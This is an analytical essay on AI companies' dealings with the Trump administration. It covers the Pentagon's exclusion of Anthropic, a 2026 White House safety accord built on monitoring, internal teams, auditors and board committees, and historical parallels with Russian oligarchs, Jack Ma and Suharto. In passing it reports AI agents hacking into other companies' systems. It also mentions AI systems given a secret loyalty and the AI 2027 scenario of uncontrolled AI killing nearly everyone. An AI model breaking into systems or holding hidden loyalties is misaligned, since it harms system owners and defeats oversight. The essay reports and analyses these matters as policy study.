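The simplest thing a government can do to an AI company is stop buying from it. This requires no accusation, and Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to do it. To also bar a company from future contracts, officials can normally suspend or debar it, but those procedures give the company notice and a chance to defend itself.

Supply chain laws offer a faster way to exclude a company. If the September ruling survives, the 2018 act will be powerful, because the Pentagon can use it against an American supplier that has done nothing secret or malicious and can hear the company's objections afterwards. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade group CCIA, criticises the ruling for creating uncertainty for other contractors. But the act covers only what the Pentagon and its contractors use for government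 work. It gives Hegseth no power over Anthropic's private customers and doesn't let him force Anthropic to supply anything.

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. Wilfully refusing a valid order is a crime. Officials routinely use this power to get military parts, and Trump's first administration used the act to get ventilators during the coronavirus pandemic.

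Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act on Anthropic, so no court has decided whether it would have worked. Federal regulations generally let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale or wants something it does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its two limits were terms of sale. The government could have replied that it wanted exactly the model it already had, with two sentences removed from the contract. That reply is reasonable when the limits exist only in the contract, but it would be much weaker against a company that had trained its model to refuse, because the government would then have to compel engineers to build something new and do it well.

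A president who wanted to take over the company instead would need authority from Congress. The Supreme Court ruled this way when Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to keep them running during the Korean War. Lin cited that case but found that Anthropic had not proved that Trump clearly exceeded his constitutional powers when he ordered agencies to drop the company.

Measures without a legal basis can still do harm before a judge stops them. No statute authorized Hegseth's order to contractors, but for almost a month nobody could be sure of that, and law firms warned their clients to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. A company with less money or fewer private customers might have given in before Lin's first ruling.

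### When a rival is ready to step in

Hegseth was right that he had other suppliers. In September 2026, the Pentagon expected to finish moving all its classified AI work off Claude by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Its internal portal already offered Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. The move took about seven months and must have caused some disruption, but Anthropic's refusal did not leave the military without advanced AI.

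The government was less willing to do without Anthropic's next model, Mythos. On 7 April, five weeks after the designation, Anthropic announced that it would provide Mythos to selected organisations for cyber defence. Ten days later, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on it. News reports around that time said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it. Mythos was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, so officials could not replace it as easily as an ordinary chatbot. Having something its rivals lacked improved Anthropic's position, but it did not persuade the Pentagon to lift the designation.

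An executive's refusal has less effect when a rival is ready to supply the government, especially if their models are nearly interchangeable. The executive loses the contract, the government gets what it wanted from the rival, and the next executive who considers refusing knows this. Altman would be in the same position if he refused a later demand, with Google and xAI ready to replace OpenAI. Any of these executives could sincerely dislike what the government wanted and still conclude that refusing would only change who supplied it.

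Yet Amodei's refusal did have some effect. It made the disagreement public before the Pentagon got its terms, and the lawsuits made Michael's memo and emails public too. OpenAI came under pressure to explain its own limits and then to tighten them. Anthropic also survived, and government lawyers pointed to its growing revenue in the spring as evidence that the designation had done little damage. Lin largely discounted this because her order had already suspended most of the measures. On 29 September, four days after losing in Washington, the company took part in Trump's White House accord on AI.

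An executive who depended mainly on federal contracts could not count on surviving in the same way. A leader who wanted AI for something most executives would refuse would need only one capable supplier to accept. Congress could make refusal less dependent on individual executives by writing Anthropic's two limits into law. A contract for "all lawful uses" would then exclude both uses no matter who signed it, and an employee or a court could enforce the law, which is firmer than a company's terms of service.

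## The White House accord of September 2026

Amodei had lunch with Trump at the White House on 29 September 2026, four days after an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic. *'We can't stifle it': Trump says AI leaders 'have to self-police'* (Kinnard, 2026) describes a seating chart with Huang on the president's right and Musk, by then reconciled with Trump, on his left. The other guests included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. Brockman represented OpenAI, as Altman was speaking at the company's developer conference that day. Vice President JD Vance and Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, also came.

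Trump and six companies signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX (some reports list xAI instead). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

Afterwards Trump took questions on the White House driveway for about half an hour, with the executives standing behind him. "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," he said. "And they understand that they have to self-police." He called the accord "morally binding" and, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, "almost like a constitution". He also said the executives had agreed to make data centres more popular by giving money to local schools or helping to reduce energy costs. That was useful to Trump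 because opposition to data centres was hurting Republicans five weeks before the midterm elections.

### Zuckerberg's draft

The lunch followed an unusual appeal from the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs all endorsed slower development within nine hours on Saturday 12 September. Amodei had started the debate with an essay on "pacing the frontier", and Altman and Musk also wanted safety measures to catch up. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) found little urgency in the response from Trump and Congress. Huang and Zuckerberg played down the danger.

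Zuckerberg and Huang then did much of the work on the accord. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation between Zuckerberg and Johnson, who sat next to each other at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, the week before the lunch. Zuckerberg discussed principles with Huang and sent a draft to the other guests, and Huang gathered support for it. Politico confirmed the story with five people familiar with the meeting, two of whom said that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text (Stan, 2026, *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). All these sources are anonymous and Meta declined to comment, but two news organisations reported the same account.

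In August, Trump had telephoned Zuckerberg about a national AI regulator that the White House was considering. It would be modelled on FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision and can fine or expel them. Zuckerberg objected to the proposal, according to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026). He argued that the regulator's leaders should share Trump's light-touch approach, but he did not ask Trump to drop the plan. This account comes from a single White House official, by way of Business Insider. If it is right, Zuckerberg questioned a regulator that might have had real powers and, six weeks later, drafted an agreement that gave no one such powers. The regulator may still be created, since Trump said after the lunch that he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety.

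### What the companies promised

The accord describes four layers of control. Each company should have technical controls that monitor its models during training and use, for example to make sure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an outside auditor should assess them independently. A committee of independent directors should receive reports from both.

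The accord's signatories "believe each company should implement" the four layers. Connor Martin, who used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies at the US Treasury, points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that nobody could ever prove a company had broken a promise worded this way. The voluntary commitments that Biden obtained from AI companies in 2023 were more detailed.

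The accord uses "will" only near the end, where the companies say they "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". This may be the most valuable line for them, because competitors that agree on how fast to develop a product, or on what terms, risk breaking antitrust law. Amodei had asked in his essay for the government to waive those rules for safety work. Martin thinks the companies could plausibly read Trump's signature as a sign that federal antitrust officials would not enforce the rules against them. A president gives up nothing by sending that signal, and no private partner could have sent it. It protects the companies much less than a legal exemption would, because state prosecutors and private plaintiffs can also bring antitrust cases.

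The White House assigned the follow-up to an AI task force, which adopted its charter in October (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memo against Anthropic, is one of its vice chairs. On 3 December the task force and the six companies met and agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

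| Part of the accord | What each company agreed to in December |
|---|---|
| Internal safety team | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Technical controls | Announce a plan and timetable by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Independent board committee | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

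These commitments are firmer than the September text, since anyone can check in January whether Meta has hired an auditor. But the auditor has no deadline for finishing its work, and the companies set the minimum standards themselves. The promise about the board committee is softer than the others. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that each company "will aim to" have the committee meet.

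### What anyone can enforce

The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) found no stated consequences for a company that ignores the accord, and the December dates remain voluntary. Each company will choose its own auditor, and Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. The question is a good one, although Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would presumably benefit from strict accreditation rules. Congress set up a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, but the accord creates nothing similar for AI.

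Existing law still applies, and a public promise can make a company easier to sue. If a company falsely told customers or investors that an independent auditor had approved its controls, they or the government could accuse it of deception without relying on the accord. OpenAI already faces a class action over its models' break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the plaintiffs rely on a California computer crime law and argue that the AI's autonomy does not excuse OpenAI.

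Duball also noted that when Trump was asked about misuse after the lunch, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that would deal with it, but not the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry that began in the summer, before the lunch, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, as Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could be expensive and force it to change how it designs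 its models.

A subpoena gives the government far more power than the accord does, because a court can order a company to comply. The hacking incidents are an obvious justification for the inquiry, which began before the lunch and so cannot have been a response to anything the companies did there. It also continued after Anthropic and OpenAI signed. But Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and a company that has seen how the Pentagon treated Anthropic may reasonably wonder whether staying on good terms with the president would help.

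### Amodei's bill and Sacks's objection

Amodei told reporters at the White House that the accord was only "a start". In a post on X, Trump's adviser David Sacks instead praised the president for getting the companies to start "accepting responsibility". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reads the post as declaring the job done.

In November Amodei proposed a law to replace the promises. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) summarises the plan. Frontier companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to independent audits and let outside evaluators work inside the company. They would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. The government could block a model's training or release. OpenAI's leaders also argued that companies should demonstrate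 their safety measures before building more capable systems. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day.

Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules meant to restrain them for their own benefit. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) also raised the suspicion that the big labs might want regulation to keep out new competitors. Anthropic could afford audits and resident evaluators more easily than a start-up could. But the waiting period would most hurt the companies with the strongest models, because it would give slower rivals two or three months to catch up. And a company that wanted friendly regulation would be taking a strange risk by seeking to give the power to stop its training runs to an administration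 that had just tried to punish it.

The charge of capture applies at least as well to the accord that Sacks praised. The head of one signatory drafted it, and the companies will write the standards and hire the auditors. Amodei's bill, by contrast, would have to pass Congress, where opponents could amend it.

### A change of control in Congress

Three days after the lunch, Gold (2026) reported in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that industry leaders were preparing for a Democratic Congress. Democrats won control in November and will take over in January 2027, a few weeks before the accord's last deadline.

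The companies and their leaders had several ways to prepare. Leading the Future had backed candidates from both parties, Brockman had stepped back from funding it, and Musk disowned Trump's movement soon after the vote. Asking for a safety law may also help the companies with Democratic committee chairs, and those that want a single federal law to override state rules now need Democratic votes to pass it. But these political motives don't fully explain the November proposals. Anthropic had supported regulation for years, and the labs had called for a slowdown in September, when Republicans still controlled Congress.

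Trump's allies also had reasons to keep their distance from AI executives. In October, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) described AI leaders as an increasingly serious political liability in the eyes of lawmakers and the White House. The alliance had looked like a source of jobs and investment at the Stargate announcement, but it had become harder to defend to voters who disliked data centres and had read about AI agents breaking into computer systems.

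Elections limit the value of an alliance with one leader because most of what the leader can give is discretionary. When the companies signed the accord, Trump had just under 28 months left in office, and only about three with a Congress his party was certain to control. OpenAI's lease in Ohio, by comparison, runs for 20 years. A successor can abandon the accord immediately, as Trump abandoned Biden's AI safety rules on his first day, and the executive closest to the old leader may be the first person the new majority wants to question. Executives therefore have good reason to prefer benefits that are hard to take back, such as delivered chips or a closed investigation, and to seek laws that both parties support.

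Losing Congress weakens a president's promises much more than his threats. Trump will find it harder to deliver a law that overrides state AI rules, but he can still refuse an export licence or end a contract without asking Congress. This may help explain why all six companies accepted the new dates in December, a month after his party's defeat, although hiring an auditor was also a small concession.

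### Cooperation, protection or control

The accord has some value as safety cooperation. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes it as a step towards a standard for self-regulation but notes that other questions remain unanswered. Companies that distrust each other agreed on the same basic controls, and Amodei, the most prominent advocate of slower development, was willing to sign. The board committee could be especially useful. On the day of the lunch, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Another internal team would not have fixed that problem if the same executives could ignore it, but directors might have fixed it if they had heard the warnings themselves. The accord's main weakness is financial. Anthropic had an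 operating loss of $8 billion in 2025, and Martin argues that the accord does nothing to make safety more profitable than building more capable models.

There is stronger evidence that the accord helped to protect companies from regulation, at least in September. Trump had promised that morning never to "stifle" AI. Johnson, whose conversation with Zuckerberg had started the project, told reporters that the House's earlier work on AI legislation was "obsolete" and that consensus was "elusive". A signed agreement gave both men an answer to voters who wanted something done. It particularly suited Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders thought the danger was exaggerated. But Congress was already deadlocked, so the accord did not defeat a bill that would otherwise have passed. The accord also left state laws alone and mentioned possible future "laws or regulations". Within ten weeks, three of the six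 signatories were asking for binding limits, so they evidently did not regard it as a substitute for law.

Trump could also use the accord to gain informal control over the companies. Because no law defines compliance, the administration can decide for itself which companies have complied. The officials who ask about a company's progress work for a government that buys its models, licenses its chips and can investigate it. The accord also relies on independent directors. Less than two months after Nvidia signed it, Trump boasted that he had basically been "represented" at the board meeting that brought Huang back.

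But so far the accord itself has given Trump very little control. The auditors report to the companies' boards, and no official gained a right to inspect a model or stop a training run. There is no public evidence that the administration has punished Microsoft or Amazon for declining to sign. Congress, the courts and the states have lost no identifiable power because of the accord, so it does not meet the test for an executive-state coalition. It would come much closer if the administration chose the auditors, or granted contracts and export licences only to companies it considered compliant.

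## Russia, China and Indonesia: business leaders who depended on rulers

The alliances around Trump are less than two years old, and nobody knows how they will end. The outcomes of older alliances between rulers and business leaders in Russia, China and Indonesia help to show who wins when the two sides need each other and then fall out.

### Loans for shares and the 1996 election

In 1995 the Russian government was very short of money. It had budgeted for about $1.9 billion from selling state companies but had raised only about $36 million by September. *"Loans for Shares" Revisited* (Treisman, 2010) describes how a banker, Vladimir Potanin, proposed that businessmen lend the government money and hold shares in state companies as security. The government borrowed about $800 million this way against shares in 12 companies, including the oil producers Yukos and Sibneft and the metals company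 Norilsk Nickel. If it did not repay by September 1996, the lenders could auction the shares and keep 30% of any profit. It did not repay, and the lenders usually sold the shares to themselves.

The organisers rigged the auctions to keep competitors out. The first was held in the Siberian town of Surgut, whose airport mysteriously closed that day. An oil company's own pension fund won the right to lend against the company's shares. More than once, a disqualified bidder opened his envelope to show that he had offered tens of millions of dollars more than the winner.

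Mikhail Khodorkovsky gained Yukos this way, Boris Berezovsky gained Sibneft and Potanin gained Norilsk Nickel. Russians called them and a few other tycoons oligarchs. Treisman agrees that the auctions looked corrupt but thinks critics exaggerated how cheaply the shares were sold. The three men paid between 13% and 45% less than the shares' market price in October 1995, while governments in ten other emerging markets sold shares at an average discount of about 34%. The managers of two other oil companies bought shares in their own firms at larger discounts of 69% and 89%.

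The lenders had a stake in the presidential election of June 1996 because it fell between the loans and the sale of the shares. In late 1995 many people expected the Communist candidate, Gennady Zyuganov, to beat President Boris Yeltsin and annul the deals, probably without compensation. According to one associate, the investor George Soros refused to put money into Berezovsky's bid and warned that Berezovsky would lose everything.

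Former prime minister Yegor Gaidar thought Zyuganov might have been unbeatable without the scheme. Treisman is less sure, because the tycoons had plenty of other reasons to fear a Communist president. Vladimir Gusinsky won nothing in the auctions but still used his television channel, NTV, to support Yeltsin. Tompson (2004), in *Putin and the ‘Oligarchs’*, adds that the state money diverted to Yeltsin's campaign far exceeded what the businessmen gave.

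These men's arrangement with Yeltsin would have counted as an executive-state coalition if they had run AI companies. Parliament had banned the sale of state shares in oil companies, but the loans let the government hand the shares over anyway. After the election Potanin joined the government. Berezovsky boasted that he and six other bankers controlled half the Russian economy, but Treisman calculates that their main industrial companies' revenues came to about 6% of national output. Such boasts were a poor guide to how the oligarchs would fare under a less friendly president.

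### What Putin offered in 2000

Vladimir Putin won the presidency in March 2000. That spring and summer, prosecutors and police pressured the leading businessmen one at a time. They jailed Gusinsky, raided four subsidiaries of the oil company TNK and tried to overturn the sale of Norilsk Nickel. Dikun's *The Kremlin Changes the Oligarchs' Diapers* mentions that Potanin received a letter from the deputy prosecutor general on 10 July about events in 1995.

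Putin then intervened to protect several of the same men. He criticised Gusinsky's detention and met Potanin, and federal prosecutors soon settled the Norilsk case out of court. A private meeting with Putin helped the head of Lukoil, another oil company, quell rumours that he was about to be arrested. Tompson calls this a "catch-and-release" campaign, and it taught each businessman that the police could ruin him and that the president could stop them.

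On 28 July Putin met 21 of Russia's top businessmen at the Kremlin. According to Michigan Public, he reportedly told them, "You built this state yourself, to a great degree," and said they had no reason to complain about it. According to Newsday, later reports described a deal in which the businessmen would stay out of politics and Putin would leave their wealth alone.

Nobody wrote this deal down. Boris Nemtsov, the politician who brokered the meeting, had suggested a charter under which the Kremlin would suspend criminal investigations of the oligarchs and they would promise to obey the law. The Kremlin refused to draw one up, RFE/RL reported at the time, and it invited neither Gusinsky nor Berezovsky to the meeting. Putin said there would be no political campaign to redistribute property, but he never promised not to prosecute old cases of fraud or tax evasion. Tompson thinks the businessmen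 believed in the deal because they badly wanted reassurance, and admits believing in it at first too.

### Gusinsky, Berezovsky and Khodorkovsky

Gusinsky had backed Putin's opponents in the recent elections. Besides NTV, he owned a radio station, a daily newspaper and a news magazine, according to CPJ's *European Court of Human Rights condemns Russia in media case*. On 13 June 2000, an investigator had him jailed on suspicion of fraud and released him three days later.

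*Case of Gusinskiy v. Russia* (2004), a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, describes how the acting press minister offered to drop the charges if Gusinsky sold his company, Media Most, to the state-controlled gas company Gazprom at a price Gazprom would set. Gusinsky signed a contract on 20 July. An annex, which the minister also signed, made the sale conditional on the prosecution ending. Six days later the investigator closed the case and cited the transfer of the shares as a sign of "sincere repentance".

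Gusinsky left Russia the same day, and Media Most refused to honour a contract signed under duress. Gazprom then complained to prosecutors, who opened a new fraud case. In December a Moscow court ruled the new investigation unlawful, but a higher court overturned the ruling ten days later. Spain refused to extradite Gusinsky. In 2004, three years after Gazprom took control of NTV, the European judges concluded that Russia had violated Gusinsky's rights by using his detention partly to intimidate him, and awarded him 88,000 euros for legal costs.

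Berezovsky had helped Putin's rise and the Kremlin's victory in the 1999 parliamentary elections, and he had a large say in running Russia's biggest television channel. But he was unpopular and ambitious, and Putin did not want to look indebted to him. In Tompson's account, Putin punished Berezovsky for having helped him, whereas he punished Gusinsky for opposing him. Prosecutors pursued Berezovsky too, and he went into exile and died in England in 2013.

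Khodorkovsky lasted longer. He had turned Yukos from one of Russia's most disreputable companies into what many observers considered its best governed. But he contradicted Putin in public and was open about his political ambitions. He also planned to sell part of Yukos, newly merged with Sibneft, to an American oil company. The sale would have improved his exit option, much as OpenAI has improved its own in the Emirates. A large American shareholder would have made Yukos harder to bully, and Tompson thinks this was probably one of the reasons the Kremlin attacked when it did.

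Police arrested one of Yukos's main shareholders in July 2003 and Khodorkovsky that October. Many of the charges were probably true, but prosecutors could have brought similar ones against hundreds of companies. Several concerned matters that Yukos had already settled with the state. The Irish Times' *Russia's oligarchs powerless to oppose Putin over Ukraine invasion* reports that Khodorkovsky spent ten years in prison. The government broke up Yukos, once worth $40 billion, and most of it went to the state oil company Rosneft, according to The Moscow Times' *European Top Human Rights Court Rejects Russia's Appeal Over Yukos*.

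Political motive was harder to prove in Khodorkovsky's case. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Khodorkovskiy v. Russia* (2011) found several violations of his rights, but not the abuse of power it had found in Gusinsky's case. Few rulers put that kind of bargain in writing, but Gusinsky had an annex signed by a minister.

The other oligarchs did little to help. They sent Putin a letter on Gusinsky's behalf in 2000 but then did nothing more for him. Some had reason to welcome a competitor's fall. In late 2003 the oil company Surgutneftegaz paid $66 million for a drilling licence that the state had taken from Yukos. Yukos had earlier bid $500 million for it.

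### A promise nobody could enforce

Tompson explains the failure of the 2000 bargain as a commitment problem, in which people cannot trust a partner's promise because nobody can enforce it later. Formal models of coalitions start from the same problem. Russia had no court or parliament strong enough to hold Putin to his word, so even if he was sincere in July 2000, he could not assure the businessmen that he would keep his promise once he was stronger. He could not fully bind his own officials either, and some of them profited from selling protection to businessmen whose property was insecure.

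The businessmen could not credibly promise to leave politics. Decisions about taxes and licences affected their profits every day, and anyone who stopped lobbying would lose out to competitors who continued. They kept lobbying and stalled higher taxes on oil. Because the deal was never written down, Putin could decide afterwards what counted as breaking it.

Control of the police and prosecutors outweighed money and television. Almost every fortune made in the 1990s depended on something a prosecutor could call a crime, so the state always had a charge available. It could arrest the owners one by one, and each owner who stayed free had a reason to keep quiet. A television channel could broadcast criticism of the arrests, but the state could take over the channel. Putin also kept control of the oil pipelines, and the public supported his power much more than the oligarchs' wealth. Khodorkovsky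 had understood the imbalance in 2001, when he said that Russia's government machine had "always been much stronger than any individual or any company".

The oligarchs' economic importance gave them some protection as a group. An attack on all of them in 2000 would have reduced tax revenue and driven money abroad, so Putin proceeded carefully. But although he needed oil companies, he did not need Khodorkovsky in particular. By Treisman's figures, production at the oil companies sold to oligarchs rose by 62% between 1999 and 2003, compared with 15% at three state-owned companies. Most of Yukos still went to Rosneft, one of those three. A government that depended on an AI company could likewise decide that it needed the models and the engineers but could replace the chief executive, even if the company then did worse.

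### Jack Ma and Ant Group

The Chinese state ended the influence of Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, over finance without having to jail him. In the autumn of 2020 Ma controlled Ant Group, a payments and lending company that was about to sell shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong. It expected to raise about $34 billion, a record for an initial public offering. On 24 October Ma gave a speech in Shanghai criticising financial regulators and accusing Chinese banks of thinking like pawnshops. Regulators summoned him on 2 November. The next day the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing, two days before trading was due to start.

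The Wall Street Journal reported that China's leader, Xi Jinping, had personally decided to stop the sale. Regulators also had a legitimate reason to worry. Ant arranged a huge number of consumer loans but kept only about 2% of them on its own books, so banks would have taken most of the losses if borrowers defaulted. But that problem had existed for years, and the suspension came ten days after the speech.

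Ma disappeared from public view for almost three months and then spent long periods abroad. In January 2023 he gave up control of Ant, keeping only about 6% of the votes. SpaceX, by comparison, kept its federal contracts after Musk called for Trump's impeachment in 2025.

On 17 February 2025 Xi met leading technology founders in Beijing and encouraged them to expand. Ma sat in the front row. Liang Wenfeng, whose company DeepSeek had just surprised American investors with a cheap and capable AI model, also attended. Xi needed these companies because China's economy was weak and the United States was restricting its access to chips. But Ma's fall and his return to favour had both depended on Xi, just as the businessmen frightened by Putin's prosecutors had depended on Putin to rescue them.

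### AI staff, their families and Manus

About two weeks after that meeting, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. The controls became much tighter in 2026. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have faced limits on foreign travel since early that year. China had previously applied such limits mostly to executives of state companies and scientists in sensitive fields.

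In September officials began to extend the limits to families. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026) summarises the same Bloomberg report, which relied on anonymous sources. The people affected include founders of well-known start-ups. The spouses and children of some AI and chip executives must now get permission for even a short trip abroad. This is not a complete travel ban, and it is unclear whether it covers the families of everyone under restriction.

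The government has also published formal rules, which took effect on 15 September. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports that the government can bar citizens from leaving China if they break technology export rules and the breach endangers industrial or technological security. China's internet regulator said the new rules target people involved in illegal cross-border activities, not ordinary travellers, but *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) describes alarm among citizens and foreign companies.

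The state's reason for this is understandable, since AI engineers can take much of what they know to a competitor abroad, whereas an oil field stays where it is when its owner flees. Officials became more worried after Meta paid $2 billion in December 2025 for Manus, a start-up whose AI agent browses the internet and writes reports. Manus had begun in China but moved to Singapore that summer and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

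The Chinese government still had power over Manus after the move. In April 2026 it blocked the sale on national security grounds, although Meta had already completed it. By June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems, and the founders were looking for $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, 2026). In August Manus announced that it would become independent again (CNA, *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal*, 2026). Khodorkovsky had also looked for an American buyer, but the Russian authorities acted before he could complete a sale.

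Chinese AI companies also face state interference at home. InternetUA relays a report that the internet regulator was checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had sent users' requests to Anthropic's Claude. The government also decides which American chips they may import, including Nvidia's. The founders get a protected market and official encouragement, but they have almost no way to end the relationship, so it is hard to call them partners in a coalition. The controls also have a drawback for the state because, according to Bloomberg, they may lead ambitious specialists to emigrate early in their careers, before officials consider them important enough to keep in the country.

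### What investors thought a connection to Suharto was worth

Suharto ruled Indonesia for 31 years, until 1998, and his family amassed an estimated $15 billion to $35 billion, according to *Does Democratization Promote Competition*. Companies close to him did well, but it was hard to know how much of their value came from the connection and how much from good management. In *Estimating the Value of Political Connections* (2001), the economist Raymond Fisman separated the two by looking at how share prices on the Jakarta stock exchange moved when there were rumours that Suharto was ill. These rumours had no bearing on how well a company was run, so if shares in well-connected companies fell further than others, investors must have been pricing in the possible loss of the connection.

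Fisman used a Jakarta consulting firm's ratings of how much Indonesia's 25 largest business groups depended on political connections. The ratings ran from 1 to 5, and companies owned by Suharto's children got a 5. The groups included 79 companies listed on the exchange. Fisman identified six episodes between 1995 and 1997 when investors heard bad news about Suharto's health, and compared how the companies' shares performed.

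In all six episodes the more dependent companies did worse, and the gap was wider when the rumour seemed more serious. Fisman measured seriousness by how far the whole Jakarta market fell, after subtracting what movements in other Asian markets could explain. For each 1% fall in the market, companies lost about 0.28 percentage points more for every extra point on the dependence scale.

These rumours made it more likely, but not certain, that Suharto would leave office, so Fisman had to estimate the effect of his sudden death. Investment bankers in Jakarta most often guessed that the market would fall 20%. With that figure, Fisman's equation gives an extra loss of 0.19 + (0.28 × 20), or about 5.8 percentage points, for each step up the scale. The most dependent companies are four steps above the least dependent, so they would have lost about 23 percentage points more.

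The 23-point figure is much less certain than the pattern behind it. Fisman warns that the figure requires an inference "quite far out of sample", because no rumour had caused anything like a 20% fall. The ratings were also the consultants' subjective judgments. But Fisman did check whether dependent companies reacted more strongly to any bad news. When Indonesia let its currency float in August 1997, at the start of the Asian financial crisis, their shares did no worse over the following week than those of other companies.

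Suharto's fall in May 1998 could not show how much companies' share prices depended on their ties to him, because it coincided with riots, a currency collapse and an international rescue, and his successor was a longtime ally. Fisman found no systematic relationship between companies' dependence on Suharto and their share prices over that period.

A business leader who depends on one ruler therefore has a strong financial reason to keep that ruler in office. Russia's lenders had the same reason in 1996, because they would have lost their new companies if the Communists had won. The June 2025 fall in Tesla's shares suggests that American investors also factor a president's goodwill into share prices, although one day's fall is much weaker evidence than Fisman's six episodes. An AI executive in this position might help a president weaken an election or a court without wanting political power,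 because the company would be worth much less under the next president.

### How far the comparisons hold

American courts and elections give business leaders protection that Gusinsky and Ma did not have. Anthropic could fight the Pentagon in court, and nobody arrested Amodei or forced him to sell the company. An executive who loses Trump's favour can also wait for the next president, an option Khodorkovsky did not have under Putin. Prosecutors in a democracy can still abuse their discretion, and the Russian cases show how useful that would be to a leader the courts did not restrain.

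Famous cases are also a biased sample, because historians and journalists remember arrests and vanished billionaires better than quiet bargains. Potanin accepted Putin's terms and was still a billionaire in 2008. Forbes listed 87 Russian billionaires that year, only eight of whom had anything to do with the loans-for-shares auctions. Tompson cites the political scientist Andrew Barnes, who thought that the oligarchs had moved much of their political activity to regional governments, and that the state under Putin did not necessarily act differently from before. Rulers may win most open fights while business leaders get much of what they want the rest of the time.

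None of the older businessmen owned a technology that could replace soldiers or officials. Khodorkovsky's oil brought in tax revenue, but jailing him took investigators, judges and prison guards, and they obeyed Putin. If AI systems did part of that work, the executive who supplied them might be able to withhold them or give them a secret loyalty. A ruler who controlled the same systems would be stronger than Putin was in 2003, because he would rely on fewer people who could refuse an order. The Chinese government has already begun to restrict the travel of its AI founders, while it still relies on human police.

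## Scenarios of an alliance once AI is far more capable

No government can yet replace its police and soldiers with AI, so there are no real cases of an alliance between an executive and a leader under those conditions. Researchers have written scenarios and forecasts instead. These cannot show what will happen, but anyone who writes a month-by-month scenario has to decide what each partner controls and when one of them stops needing the other.

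### The committee in *AI 2027*

The best-known scenario is *AI 2027* (2025), by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and three colleagues. Vice President Vance has read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI overtakes human researchers during 2027. In one ending, AI that nobody controls kills nearly everyone. In the other, the "slowdown" ending, a small committee of executives and officials stays in control.

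In *AI 2027*, the relationship starts in February 2027, when OpenBrain shows its newest model to officials. The company wants to stay on good terms with the executive branch, which is almost the only body that could still stop it. When somebody suggests nationalising OpenBrain, the President defers to advisers from the technology industry, who warn that this would destroy what makes the company valuable.

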